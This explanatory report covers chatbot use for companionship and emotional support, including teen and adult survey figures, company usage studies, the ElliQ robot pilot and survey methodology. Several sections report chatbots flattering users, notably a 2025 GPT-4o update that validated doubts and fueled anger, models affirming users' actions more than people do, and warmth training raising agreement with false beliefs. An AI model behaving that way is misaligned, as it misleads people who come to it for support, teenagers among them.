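# Chatbots for companionship and emotional support: teen surveys, dependence, access to help and boundaries

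## What it means to use a chatbot for company or emotional support

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. People use chatbots to write emails, look things up and finish homework. Many also turn to them when they feel lonely, stressed or unsure what to do about something in their lives. Using a chatbot for company or emotional support can therefore involve several different activities.

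A fifteen-year-old who has failed a chemistry test opens ChatGPT late at night and asks whether the result will ruin her grades. ChatGPT might give her advice by working out how much one test counts toward the term and suggesting she ask about a retake. It might also comfort her by saying that most people panic after a bad mark and that one test does not make her stupid. If she then keeps typing for another hour about her teacher, a friend who has stopped answering her messages and a show she likes, and comes back the next night for more, the test hardly matters and she is using ChatGPT for company.

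Using a chatbot for emotional support means turning to it for comfort or advice about feelings or personal problems. Using one for companionship means talking to it for company, as one would to a friend or partner. The girl did both that evening, and the evening began with a question that was partly arithmetic, so whether a survey counts her depends a good deal on its wording.

*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) sorts Reddit discussions about using chatbots for company or emotional support by the need behind them. Some people wanted companionship or intimacy, some wanted help with coping, and others wanted to think through moral, existential or spiritual questions. They turned to a chatbot because it is available at any hour, lets them stay anonymous, does not judge them and puts no burden on a friend. People who post on Reddit may not resemble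 other users, so the study identifies kinds of use but does not show how common each one is.

### Three kinds of product

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are general-purpose chatbots. Their makers built them for many tasks, and people also use them for company or support. A companion app, such as Replika or Character.AI, is designed for ongoing personal conversation with a simulated character. A therapy chatbot delivers a psychological treatment or part of one.

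Companion apps differ a lot. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five popular ones screen by screen. Replika gives the user a single character, an animated figure in a room the user can decorate, with a diary that makes the character seem to have been busy while the app was closed. Nomi has the user describe the character in free text and offers voice calls and group chats with several characters. HiWaifu is more like a catalogue of anime characters for role-play. The number of active apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 337 in July 2025, according to a count that Rauh and colleagues cite.

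Therapy chatbots have typically followed a structure. Huang and colleagues list reflective prompts, guided coping strategies and exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy, a treatment that works on the links between thoughts, feelings and actions. Such a chatbot might ask the girl to write down the thought "I'm going to fail the year", list the evidence for and against it, and then rate how strongly she still believes it. A general-purpose chatbot may suggest the same exercise, but it doesn't have to, and the conversation can move away from the exercise at any point.

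People use general assistants and companion chatbots in overlapping ways. In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) asked 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users to rank sixteen roles the chatbot might play for them. ChatGPT users ranked "assistant" first and Replika users ranked "friend" first, much as the products' marketing would suggest. But "advisor" came third for ChatGPT and second for Replika, and some interviewees used Replika as a writing assistant or ChatGPT as a confidant. Everyone in the sample used the product for more than three hours a week, so the overlap may well be smaller among occasional users.

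How people label their own chatbot use also depends on the question. In the survey behind *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 11.8% of chatbot users chose companionship as their main reason for use, but 51.0% used terms like "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when describing the relationship in their own words.

*A Life of Its Own* (2026) says that companions and assistants increasingly run on the same software, and distinguishes them by the purpose of the relationship and the settings that serve it. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises families on media, used a broad definition in its 2025 survey of teenagers. According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks*, it defined AI companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", which included ChatGPT and Claude as well as Replika.

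The type of product still matters because it sets the defaults. ChatGPT opens with an empty text box, while a companion app opens with a character who has a name and a face. People's habits differ accordingly. According to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, cited by Axios, companion apps get more than ten times as many monthly sessions as general assistant apps.

### How a chatbot produces a supportive reply

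Today's general-purpose chatbots and companion apps run on large language models, programs that have learned from an enormous body of writing to predict what comes next in a document. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* explains how prediction alone can produce sympathetic replies. To continue a forum thread in which someone has just failed an exam, for example, the model must produce a plausible reply from a sympathetic stranger. The developer then formats a conversation as a script between a user and an assistant, and the model fills in the assistant's lines. On this account, the user is talking to a character in a machine-written story. Anthropic presents this as a theory and says it is unsure how complete it is.

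Further training shapes the character. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that developers usually train the model on examples of good replies first, then use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Some signals measure whether a reply is correct or safe. Others measure whether people like it, based on paid raters' choices between two replies or users' thumbs-up ratings.

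Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user, though researchers define its scope differently. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies the narrow case, in which a model endorses something false because the user appears to believe it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds "social sycophancy", the affirmation of a user's actions, outlook or self-image. A reply can be sycophantic in the second sense but not the first. For example, if a user says they think they did something wrong and the chatbot answers that they did what was right for them, it affirms their actions while contradicting their stated belief.

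Training can amplify a mild preference among raters. In the idealized model that Shapira and colleagues analyze, training multiplies the probability of each possible reply by e^(β × score), where β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose the untrained model is equally likely to reassure the girl falsely or to correct her gently, and the false reassurance scores one point higher. Training then raises the probability of false reassurance from 50% to 73% if β is 1, and to 88% if β is 2.

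The same pressure reduces flattery when corrections score higher than agreement. To see how often agreement scores higher, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user voiced a mistaken belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them all with publicly available reward models, which are programs that learn to imitate human ratings. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, a large share given that the user was wrong in every case. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply.

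A thumbs-up button has that arrangement. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, whose new reward signals included thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, even validating users' doubts and fueling their anger, and the company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI initially thought that several changes had together weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

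Outside that episode, the tendency was milder but widespread. Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models, including GPT-4o and its contemporaries, and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Participants in the same project rated the flattering replies as better, which helps explain why a company that trains its models on user approval keeps producing models that flatter.

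Developers also give the assistant a set personality through character training, which *Open Character Training* (2025) describes as a way to make the assistant more engaging and to encourage traits "like curiosity, open-mindedness, and thoughtfulness". In a companion app, the user supplies much of the personality and may choose the character's age, looks, life story and "thoughts".

Training a chatbot to sound warm can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) retrained five models on replies rewritten to sound friendlier and more empathetic. Error rates on factual and medical questions rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, and the warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm a user's false belief. When the message also expressed sadness, the gap in error rates between the warm and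 original models widened to 11.9 points. Three of the models, when retrained in a cold, blunt style instead, showed no comparable decline, so the warmth itself probably caused it. All five are older models, and newer ones may handle the trade-off better. The pattern is still a concern for emotional support, where sad messages are normal.

A chatbot's personality is also less stable than it looks. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a pattern in the internal activity of three openly available models that tracks how close each one is to its default assistant character. Coding and how-to questions kept the models near the default. Emotional disclosures moved them away from it, sometimes into behavior the developers had trained them to avoid. Other programs played the distressed users, so the experiment shows that this drift can happen but not how often it happens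 with real people.

Within one conversation, a chatbot can refer back to what was said earlier because the model processes the whole exchange again each time it writes a reply. To remember anything across conversations, the system has to store notes. *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents through Persistent Memory* (2025) describes one design, in which a user profile starts as a form with empty categories and a language model fills it in and revises it as the person talks. If a teenager's profile includes "failed chemistry test, worried about grade", next week's conversation can open with a question about the retake. To the teenager, that may feel like being remembered by a friend.

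Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) write in *The User-In-Context Framework* that a user at the five-hundredth exchange faces a meaningfully different chatbot from the one at the tenth, partly because of the user's own messages. Memory can also make a chatbot more sycophantic. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chats from 38 American students, condensed them into memory profiles and had five models answer requests for personal advice with and without the profiles. With the profiles, overly agreeable answers increased by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. The profiles made no significant difference to Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1, so memory apparently doesn't have to make a chatbot more sycophantic.

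### From ELIZA to voice

In 1966, MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a chatbot whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements back into questions. Some users confided in it even though it didn't understand what their words meant. Replika launched in 2017 as a companion and, according to Manoli and colleagues, grew from 2 million users in early 2018 to more than 30 million by August 2024, with a surge during the isolation of the pandemic. Character.AI, where users create and share characters, opened to the public in September 2022. ChatGPT followed that November and reached 100 million users within two months, introducing fluent chatbot conversation to many people who had never looked for a companion app. OpenAI added spoken conversation in 2023. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added animated companions to Grok, its general-purpose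 chatbot.

### Terms for outcomes and kinds of study

Loneliness is the felt gap between the relationships a person has and those they want. A teenager can be lonely at a full lunch table, or alone in their room without being lonely. Emotional dependence means needing a chatbot to manage one's feelings and becoming distressed when it is unavailable. Problematic use is use that a person struggles to control and that harms other parts of life, such as sleep or schoolwork. Long hours of use don't by themselves establish dependence or problematic use. Someone can chat for two hours every evening and not mind when the service goes down, while someone who uses it for ten minutes a day may be unable to calm down without it.

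Whether a study can show that chatbots cause any of this depends on how it collects its data. A cross-sectional survey, which questions people only once, can show that two things occur together but not whether one causes the other. For example, Manoli and colleagues found that their Replika users reported more depression than their ChatGPT users. Perhaps depressed people seek out Replika, or perhaps Replika makes people more depressed. Something else might also lead to both Replika use and depression, such as money trouble, since the Replika group had lower incomes.

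In a longitudinal study, researchers question the same people repeatedly, so they can establish which of two things came first. If teenagers who were lonelier in September chat more with chatbots by December, even after the researchers allow for how much they chatted in September, then the loneliness came first. The researchers still cannot rule out that another event, such as a house move or a breakup, caused both.

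A randomized trial deals with that by assigning people to conditions by chance. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways the researchers never thought of, so the researchers can attribute a later difference to the condition. Fabes and colleagues describe a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that compared text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice. Such controlled conditions are somewhat removed from ordinary life. People who chat because they are in a study may differ from people who chat because they want to, and a few weeks is short for a relationship. A trial also tests only the comparison it sets up. If every participant gets a chatbot and only the voice varies, the results don't show how those people would have fared without a chatbot.

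## How adults of different ages use chatbots for company and support

About one in ten American adults uses chatbots for emotional support, and among adults under 30 the share is one in five. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, conducted from February 17 to 23, 2026.

Pew asked adults whether they ever use a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", and 49% said yes. It then asked those 2,605 people, "Do you ever use artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?", with a list that included "For emotional support or advice" and "For companionship". Among these chatbot users, 20% said yes to emotional support or advice and 8% to companionship. That amounts to 10% and 4% of all adults, including those who never use a chatbot.

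Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) gives the answers by age group. The table's last column divides Pew's figure for emotional support by its figure for chatbot use. Pew rounds both figures, so the results for the age groups are approximate, especially for people over 50.

| Age | People surveyed | Use chatbots | Use them for emotional support or advice | Use them for companionship | Emotional support, as a share of chatbot users |
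|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 723 | 66% | 20% | 7% | about 30% |
| 30–49 | 1,774 | 61% | 13% | 6% | about 21% |
| 50–64 | 1,323 | 42% | 4% | 2% | about 10% |
| 65 and over | 1,290 | 23% | 2% | 1% | about 9% |
| All adults | 5,119 | 49% | 10% | 4% | 20% |

Adults under 30 are ten times as likely as those 65 and over to use a chatbot for emotional support. Much of that gap exists because most older people don't use chatbots at all. Among chatbot users, the ratio is roughly three to one. Adults under 30 also turn to chatbots for support noticeably more often than those aged 30 to 49, but differences in overall chatbot use explain much less of this gap, since the two groups use chatbots at nearly the same rate. Their rates of use for companionship are too close to tell apart, given margins of error of 4.3 percentage points for adults under 30 and 2.6 for those aged 30 to 49.

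The wording probably raises the support figure, because "ever" includes people who did it only once and "emotional support or advice" could include someone who asked how to word an apology to a sister. The figure may also miss some people, because the first question names only general-purpose chatbots and a Replika user might not think to say yes. Pew separately asked half of its sample about Character.AI, and 3% of adults and 7% of those under 30 said they use it.

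Few chatbot users think chatbots have changed their personal lives much. Gottfried and colleagues found that 74% of users thought chatbots neither helped nor hurt their happiness, while 16% saw some help and 9% some harm. 13% thought chatbots helped their relationships with other people, and 15% thought they hurt them. But most of these users go to chatbots for information, so their answers may not describe the smaller group who go for comfort.

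Americans are more negative about what chatbots do for other people. *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes a second Pew survey, of 3,488 adults in June 2026. In it, 39% said chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, and 19% said the opposite. Opinion was more evenly split on using them to deal with stress, with 29% seeing mostly harm and 22% mostly benefit. Pew Research Center found that about half of adults under 30 thought chatbots hurt lonely people. This age group uses chatbots most for support and is also especially doubtful about them, though the doubters may mostly be young people who don't use them this way.

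### What the companies find in real conversations

Survey answers depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. The companies that run chatbots can count conversations instead. They use software to read them, partly because there are millions and partly because they are private.

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) drew on a random sample of about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025. A small Claude model excluded those whose main purpose was to produce a piece of writing, such as a cover letter or a short story, then checked the rest against six categories: counseling, coaching in personal growth, advice about relationships with other people, companionship, romantic roleplay and sexual roleplay. Anthropic called a conversation "affective" if it fitted one or more of these, but counted roleplay only if the user had sent at least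 four messages. Asking how to tell a brother that you will miss the wedding would count, but asking Claude to write a wedding toast would not.

By this method, 2.9% of conversations were affective. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%, and romantic or sexual roleplay less than 0.1%. Claude is open only to adults, and Anthropic trains it to discourage romantic and sexual roleplay, so the shares on companion apps are presumably very different. Some long conversations that began as coaching or counseling turned into companionship.

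To check Claude's classifications, three people labeled 100 conversations that users had chosen to share with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports 84.3% agreement between them and Claude on the type of affective conversation, and 93.9% on whether the user mainly wanted a piece of writing. In a separate check, Claude identified conversations that mattered emotionally to the user, whatever their subject, and the six categories covered 86% of them. The rest often involved medical information, dreams or poems, which Anthropic had left out on purpose. The 2.9% therefore probably excludes someone who asks what a word in a frightening scan result means, even if the answer is a great comfort.

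The figures for ChatGPT are similarly low. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) drew on 1.5 million conversations. Software classified each message separately, using up to ten earlier messages as context. According to a summary by United Nations University, 1.9% of messages were classified as relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% as games and role-play.

Spoken conversations with ChatGPT are more emotional than typed ones. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, built 25 classifiers, each a yes-or-no question that a language model answers. Five broad classifiers check for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, dependence or problematic use anywhere in a conversation. If one finds any, narrower classifiers check for details, such as whether ChatGPT called the user "honey".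 In a preliminary comparison of about 400,000 conversations, most classifiers returned a yes three to ten times as often for voice as for text. The comparison doesn't show that voice makes people more emotional, because people who want to talk about their feelings may prefer to do it aloud.

### Why a small share can mean many people

Pew's 20% is a share of chatbot users, while the companies' 2 or 3% is a share of chatbot use, so both figures can be right. Suppose a woman sends ChatGPT a hundred messages in a week, two of them about a fight with her sister. She would truthfully tell Pew that she uses chatbots for emotional support or advice, but only 2% of her messages would be about it. If every user were like her, Pew would report 100% and the company 2%. Pew also asked whether people had ever used chatbots this way, while Anthropic sampled about two weeks of use.

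Users send ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University. The 1.9% that are about relationships and personal reflection come to nearly 50 million a day.

Phang and colleagues compared a random group of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with its heaviest users, and found that a small number of people produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. An average over all messages does not reveal these people. Anthropic's study could not have found them either, because a random sample rarely includes the same person twice.

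OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) later estimated that 0.15% of people active in a given week might be unusually attached to ChatGPT, and that 0.03% of messages might show such attachment. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, so the estimate amounts to at least 1.2 million people a week. By February 2026 it had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The same rate would give about 1.35 million people, though the rate may have shifted since OpenAI changed how the model responds to these users.

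OpenAI warns that estimates this small are easily distorted. If 1,000 of a million users really are unusually attached, a classifier that wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others will add about 1,000 people and double the estimate. It may also miss some users who belong in the count. The 1.2 million figure is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

### What the 2026 updates add

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. Roughly 6% were requests for personal guidance, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. That is about double the 2.9% of a year earlier, but it doesn't show that emotional use doubled, because the definition changed. The new one includes questions about careers and money and excludes people who want company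 but aren't asking what to do. Health and wellness made up 27% of the guidance conversations, work 26% and relationships 12%, so relationship questions were about 0.7% of the whole sample.

The same study looked for the sycophancy that earlier experiments had found in chatbots' advice. An automatic grader judged 9% of the guidance conversations sycophantic, but 25% of those about relationships, where Claude hears only one side of the story. In one common pattern, Claude simply agreed that the other person was in the wrong. Anthropic then trained its next models on practice scenarios based on these failures. On a deliberately difficult test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Other things had changed between the two models, so the company does not credit the new training with the whole improvement.

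OpenAI regularly publishes figures on ChatGPT use, but they are a poor guide to emotional support. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, sorts messages into asking, doing and expressing. "He left and I can't sleep" would count as expressing, while "How do I stop thinking about him?" would count as asking, the same category as questions about tax and the weather.

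OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people over 35 sent a growing share of messages in almost every country over the year to mid-2026. In France and Czechia, their share rose by more than ten percentage points. The age gap Pew found should narrow if older users pick up the habits of younger ones, but older users may stick to practical questions.

### Older adults and the ElliQ robot

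Only 2% of Americans over 65 use chatbots for emotional support, but New York State's Office for the Aging gives older people a talking tabletop robot as a companion. The robot, ElliQ, has a screen and is made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics. WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors* (2023) reports that it reminds people to take their medicine and drink water. ElliQ also starts conversations itself, so a user doesn't have to open an app or think of something to type.

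Some users value ElliQ. Fortune (2023) interviewed Elicati, whose husband of 65 years had died the previous November. She wondered whether she could have got through the following months without the device. When she fell in her TV room, ElliQ detected her calling out and phoned a neighbor and then her daughter. Another user, Niemiec, told Fortune (2026) that he likes that it remembers details about him but sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone.

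The state office and the manufacturer announced the program's best-known result, a 95% reduction in loneliness, in a joint press release (NYSOFA, 2023). *'She Makes Me Laugh'* (Small, 2026) adds that the figure applies to people who used ElliQ for at least 30 days. The phrase could mean either that 95% of them said they felt less lonely or that their loneliness fell by 95% on some scale, which would be an astonishing effect.

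It is also unclear how many people the 95% figure is based on. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, writes that a New York pilot with nearly 1,000 older adults reported a decline in loneliness. When the result was announced in August 2023, ICAA's *ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023) described a pilot with more than 800. But almost two months later, Fortune reported that just over 300 people of a planned 834 had received a device. By March 2026 the office had placed about 750 devices, according to Hoodline (2026). The original 95% is therefore probably based on 300 people at most.

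As reported, the result has no comparison group of similar people without an ElliQ. Someone who joins soon after a death may well feel less lonely some months later with or without a robot. The figure also excludes people who disliked the device and gave up within 30 days, and those who stayed may have been reluctant to criticize something they had received for free.

Some of any benefit from ElliQ could come from other people rather than from conversation with the machine, since users can join online bingo games with hundreds of other older people. The result shows only that people who kept the device tended to say they felt less lonely and used it often, about 37 times and 23 minutes a day by the state's count. Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist at the Hastings Center, told Fortune that such contact has some value but cannot replace the richness of human relationships.

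New York could still find out how much ElliQ itself contributes. In March 2026 the state had roughly 150 devices left to place. If the office held a lottery for them among about 300 applicants and surveyed everyone again a few months later, the applicants still waiting would serve as the missing comparison group.

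## How many teenagers use chatbots for emotional support, and why surveys disagree

About one in eight American teenagers has used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, according to a Pew Research Center survey of people aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, *How Teens Use and View AI*, 2026). Other recent surveys give figures of one in five, one in three or nearly three in four. The results differ so much mainly because their questions differed and, to a lesser extent, because they covered different groups of young people.

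In November 2025, the research organization RAND surveyed people aged 12 to 21 and found that 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental health advice (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 2026). An earlier RAND survey had found 13.1% (RAND, *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots*, 2026).

The highest figure comes from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. In March 2026, the nonprofit ran a broader survey that included children as young as nine, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Of the children who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it.

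Two more surveys compare countries. For the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues (2026) surveyed teenagers in the United States, Brazil and France in *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*. The polling company Gallup and the same lab surveyed people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, including the United Kingdom. The sample was 15,925 people, according to *Исследование* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Век. A third of them had used AI as a companion, according to Gault (2026) in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*.

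| Survey | Date | Ages and sample | Question | Base | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew (McClain and colleagues) | September–October 2025 | 13–17; 1,458 in the US | Ever used chatbots to "get emotional support or advice"; for "casual conversation" | All teenagers | 12%; 16% |
| RAND | November 2025 | 12–21; 1,009 in the US | Used chatbots for "advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed" | Everyone surveyed | 19.2% (13.1% in the earlier survey) |
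| Common Sense Media, 2025 | Published July 2025 | 13–17; 1,060 in the US | Ever used an "AI companion", including ChatGPT used as one | All teenagers | 72% |
| Common Sense Media, 2026 | March 2026 | 9–17; 1,204 in the US | How often they use AI for "discussing your feelings or personal problems" | The 1,032 who use AI | 37% ever |
| Digital Wellness Lab (Bickham and colleagues) | November–December 2025 | 13–17; 1,010 in the US, 928 in Brazil, 1,076 in France | How often they use chatbots to "express your thoughts and feelings" | Chatbot users | Often or almost always: US 31%, Brazil 34%, France 14% |
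| Gallup (reported by Gault) | Published November 2026 | 15–22; 15,925 in 16 countries | Whether they had used AI as a companion | Everyone surveyed | 33% |

### What counts as an AI companion

The 72% depends on Common Sense Media's broad definition of AI companions, which includes ChatGPT. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework and once asked it for a joke could reasonably have answered yes or no. One of the survey's authors suspected that some teenagers had misread the definition. If so, the 72% probably includes some ordinary use of ChatGPT.

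The other figures in that survey are much lower. Just over half of teenagers used companions at least a few times a month. About a third had used them for social interaction or relationships, which covered role-play, romance, friendship and conversation practice as well as emotional support. 12% had used them for emotional or mental health support.

Pew found the same percentage a few months later. The exact match is partly luck, because Pew asked about chatbots in general and Common Sense Media asked only about those that teenagers regarded as companions. Still, about one in eight teenagers in both surveys said yes when asked specifically about emotional support. Quoting the 72% as the share of teenagers who use chatbots for emotional support overstates it about sixfold.

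The Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026), which contains the full questionnaire, defines AI companions more narrowly, as chatbots with distinct personalities that are designed to simulate a conversation with another person. Its examples are Character.AI, CHAI, Nomi and Replika. A girl who spends an hour telling ChatGPT about her friends would count as a companion user under Common Sense Media's definition but probably not under this one.

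### Putting two surveys on the same base

Pew's 12% is a share of all teenagers, including those who never use a chatbot, while the 37% in Common Sense Media's 2026 survey is a share of children who use AI. To compare the two, we need to convert one to the same base as the other.

In the 2026 survey, 86% of children aged 9 to 17 used AI, and 37% of those users had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. That is about 32% of all children in that age group. In Pew's survey, 64% of teenagers used chatbots, and 12% of all teenagers used them for emotional support. Pew reports that this is 18% of chatbot users.

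The figures are 12% and 32% of all young people, or 18% and 37% of users. Comparing the same group reduces the gap from 25 percentage points to about 20, which leaves most of it unexplained.

The age ranges also differ, and correcting for that makes the gap larger. Common Sense Media's figures allow the same multiplication for each age group:

| Age | Use AI | Have discussed feelings or problems with it, as a share of AI users | As a share of all children |
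|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 | 81% | 29% | about 23% |
| 13–15 | 89% | 39% | about 35% |
| 16–17 | 92% | 48% | about 44% |
| All, 9–17 | 86% | 37% | about 32% |

If there are about as many children at each age, the figure for ages 13 to 17 is roughly 38%, three times Pew's figure for the same ages.

Common Sense Media also defined AI use more broadly, counting image generators, writing assistants such as Grammarly and the AI summaries above Google search results. A boy who typed "why am I always tired and sad" into Google and read the summary might have said he had used AI for a personal problem. But the word "discussing" suggests a conversation, so answers like his probably explain little of the gap.

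Pew and Common Sense Media found fairly similar levels of use among teenagers. About three in ten of Pew's teenagers used chatbots every day, and 29% of Common Sense Media's 13- to 17-year-olds used some kind of AI every day. Roughly 73% of that age group had used a chatbot, compared with 64% in Pew's survey about five months earlier. The surveys are much further apart on how many teenagers turn to chatbots for emotional support, which suggests that the gap comes from the wording of that question rather than from Common Sense Media having surveyed keener users.

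### How wording changes the answer

The girl who asked ChatGPT about her failed chemistry test could be counted in some surveys but not in others. She had discussed a problem, which fits Common Sense Media's 2026 question about "discussing your feelings or personal problems". She was also stressed, and RAND asked about advice or help when feeling stressed, among other things. Pew asked about using a chatbot to get emotional support or advice. She might say yes to that, or she might remember the conversation as a question about how much one test counts.

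Pew asked about what teenagers were looking for, while Common Sense Media asked about what they discussed. More conversations fit Common Sense Media's wording, since people can talk about a personal problem without thinking of it as seeking support. Some teenagers may also think "emotional support" is for people who aren't coping.

Some of the conversations that Common Sense Media counted may appear in Pew's survey as casual conversation, which 16% of teenagers had tried. Between 16% and 28% of teenagers had chatted casually, sought emotional support or done both, depending on how much the two groups overlap. The upper end of that range is much closer to Common Sense Media's result than Pew's 12% for emotional support is.

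The answer options also affect the results. Pew offered yes or no, while Common Sense Media offered a scale from "almost constantly" to "never", with "less than once a month" just above "never". Of the 37% who had discussed feelings or problems with AI, 14 percentage points came from children who did so less than once a month. Someone who did it twice last year may answer no to a yes-or-no question because it seems too minor to mention, but a scale gives them an option that fits.

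Regular use is much less common than any use at all. In the 2026 survey, 23% of AI users (about 20% of all children) discussed feelings or problems with AI at least monthly, and 13% (about 11% of all children) did so at least weekly. In RAND's survey, 42.8% of the people who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot did so at least monthly, which is about 8% of everyone aged 12 to 21. A newspaper could report any of these numbers as the share of young people who "use AI" for their feelings.

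The Digital Wellness Lab's scale ran from "never" to "almost always". In its American sample, 31% of chatbot users said they often or almost always used chatbots to express thoughts and feelings. If the same were true of the 64% of teenagers who use chatbots in Pew's survey, about 20% of all American teenagers would do this often. That is more than the 12% who told Pew they had ever sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot.

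Part of the explanation may be that "often" has no fixed meaning. A teenager who opens a chatbot twice a month and complains about school both times might well say "often". The lab's examples, venting and sharing personal concerns, also cover complaining without asking for anything in return.

A survey company could measure the effect of wording by randomly splitting one sample of teenagers, asking half of them Pew's question and the other half Common Sense Media's. Any difference beyond chance would come from the questions. Comparing separate surveys can't isolate the effect of wording, because their dates, samples and introductions also differ.

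### How much age matters

RAND's 19.2% is higher than Pew's 12% partly because its sample includes people up to age 21. McBain and colleagues found that the odds of having used a chatbot for mental health advice were 3.65 times as high among people aged 18 to 21 as among those aged 12 to 14, after adjusting for sex, ethnicity and several other differences.

Odds are the share of people who do something divided by the share who don't. Suppose 10% of the youngest group had asked a chatbot for advice. Their odds would be 10 to 90, or 0.11. Multiplying by 3.65 gives odds of 0.41 for the oldest group, or about 29%. For the whole sample to average 19.2%, the figure for ages 15 to 17 would have to be about 15 or 16%. The figure for Pew's age range, 13 to 17, would then be roughly 13%, very close to what Pew found.

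The 10% is only an assumption, and starting from 8% instead gives 17 or 18% for Pew's age range. Depending on the starting figure, age could explain nearly all of the difference between RAND and Pew or only a small part of it. RAND's wording could easily account for the rest, since many teenagers feel stressed without thinking they need emotional support.

Pew's surveys also show that young adults use chatbots for emotional support more than teenagers do. Teenagers and adults under 30 are about equally likely to use chatbots, at 64% and 66%. But 18% of the teenage users had sought emotional support or advice, compared with about 30% of the young adult users. Pew surveyed the adults a few months later and named slightly different products, but neither difference seems large enough to explain the whole gap.

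### How the surveys found their participants

Pew used a panel run by the research company Ipsos. Ipsos recruits households by drawing home addresses at random, so almost every household has a known chance of selection, and it gives internet access to those without it. It invited 3,516 panel members who had said they were parents of teenagers, and in 1,458 families both a parent and a teenager completed their questionnaires.

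Even so, most people say no at some stage. About 8% of the people Ipsos approaches join the panel, 33% of those who join remain active, and 45% of the active members it invited completed this survey. Multiplying the three gives a cumulative response rate of 1.2%. Pew weights the answers so the sample matches the country's teenagers on characteristics such as age, ethnicity and household income. Weighting can't correct for something Pew doesn't know about the families who declined, such as how lonely their children are.

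Teenagers could take part only through a parent, and in 449 eligible families the parent did not agree to let Ipsos contact the child. Those parents may also be stricter about chatbots, in which case Pew's sample contains too large a share of users. But 58% of the parents who took part said they would not be OK with their teenager getting emotional support from a chatbot, and a teenager who knows that may hide their use, especially when answering at home with a parent nearby. These two errors work in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which is larger.

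The Digital Wellness Lab recruited from people who had already signed up to take surveys through Alchemer, an online survey platform. It accepted only teenagers who had used a chatbot, so its results can't show how common chatbot use is among all teenagers. Private school students also seem overrepresented. In the United States, 4.4% of participants attended private boarding schools, a far higher share than in the country as a whole. In Brazil, 56% attended private schools, although most Brazilian teenagers go to public ones.

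To catch careless answers, the lab included questions such as "Please select C as the answer choice" and disqualified anyone who got them wrong. This helps with accuracy but does not make the sample more representative. Google sponsored the study and has also paid consulting fees to its lead researcher, David Bickham. The questionnaire discloses both ties to participants. They do not show that the results are wrong, and the questions about feelings and companionship do not seem designed to make Google look good.

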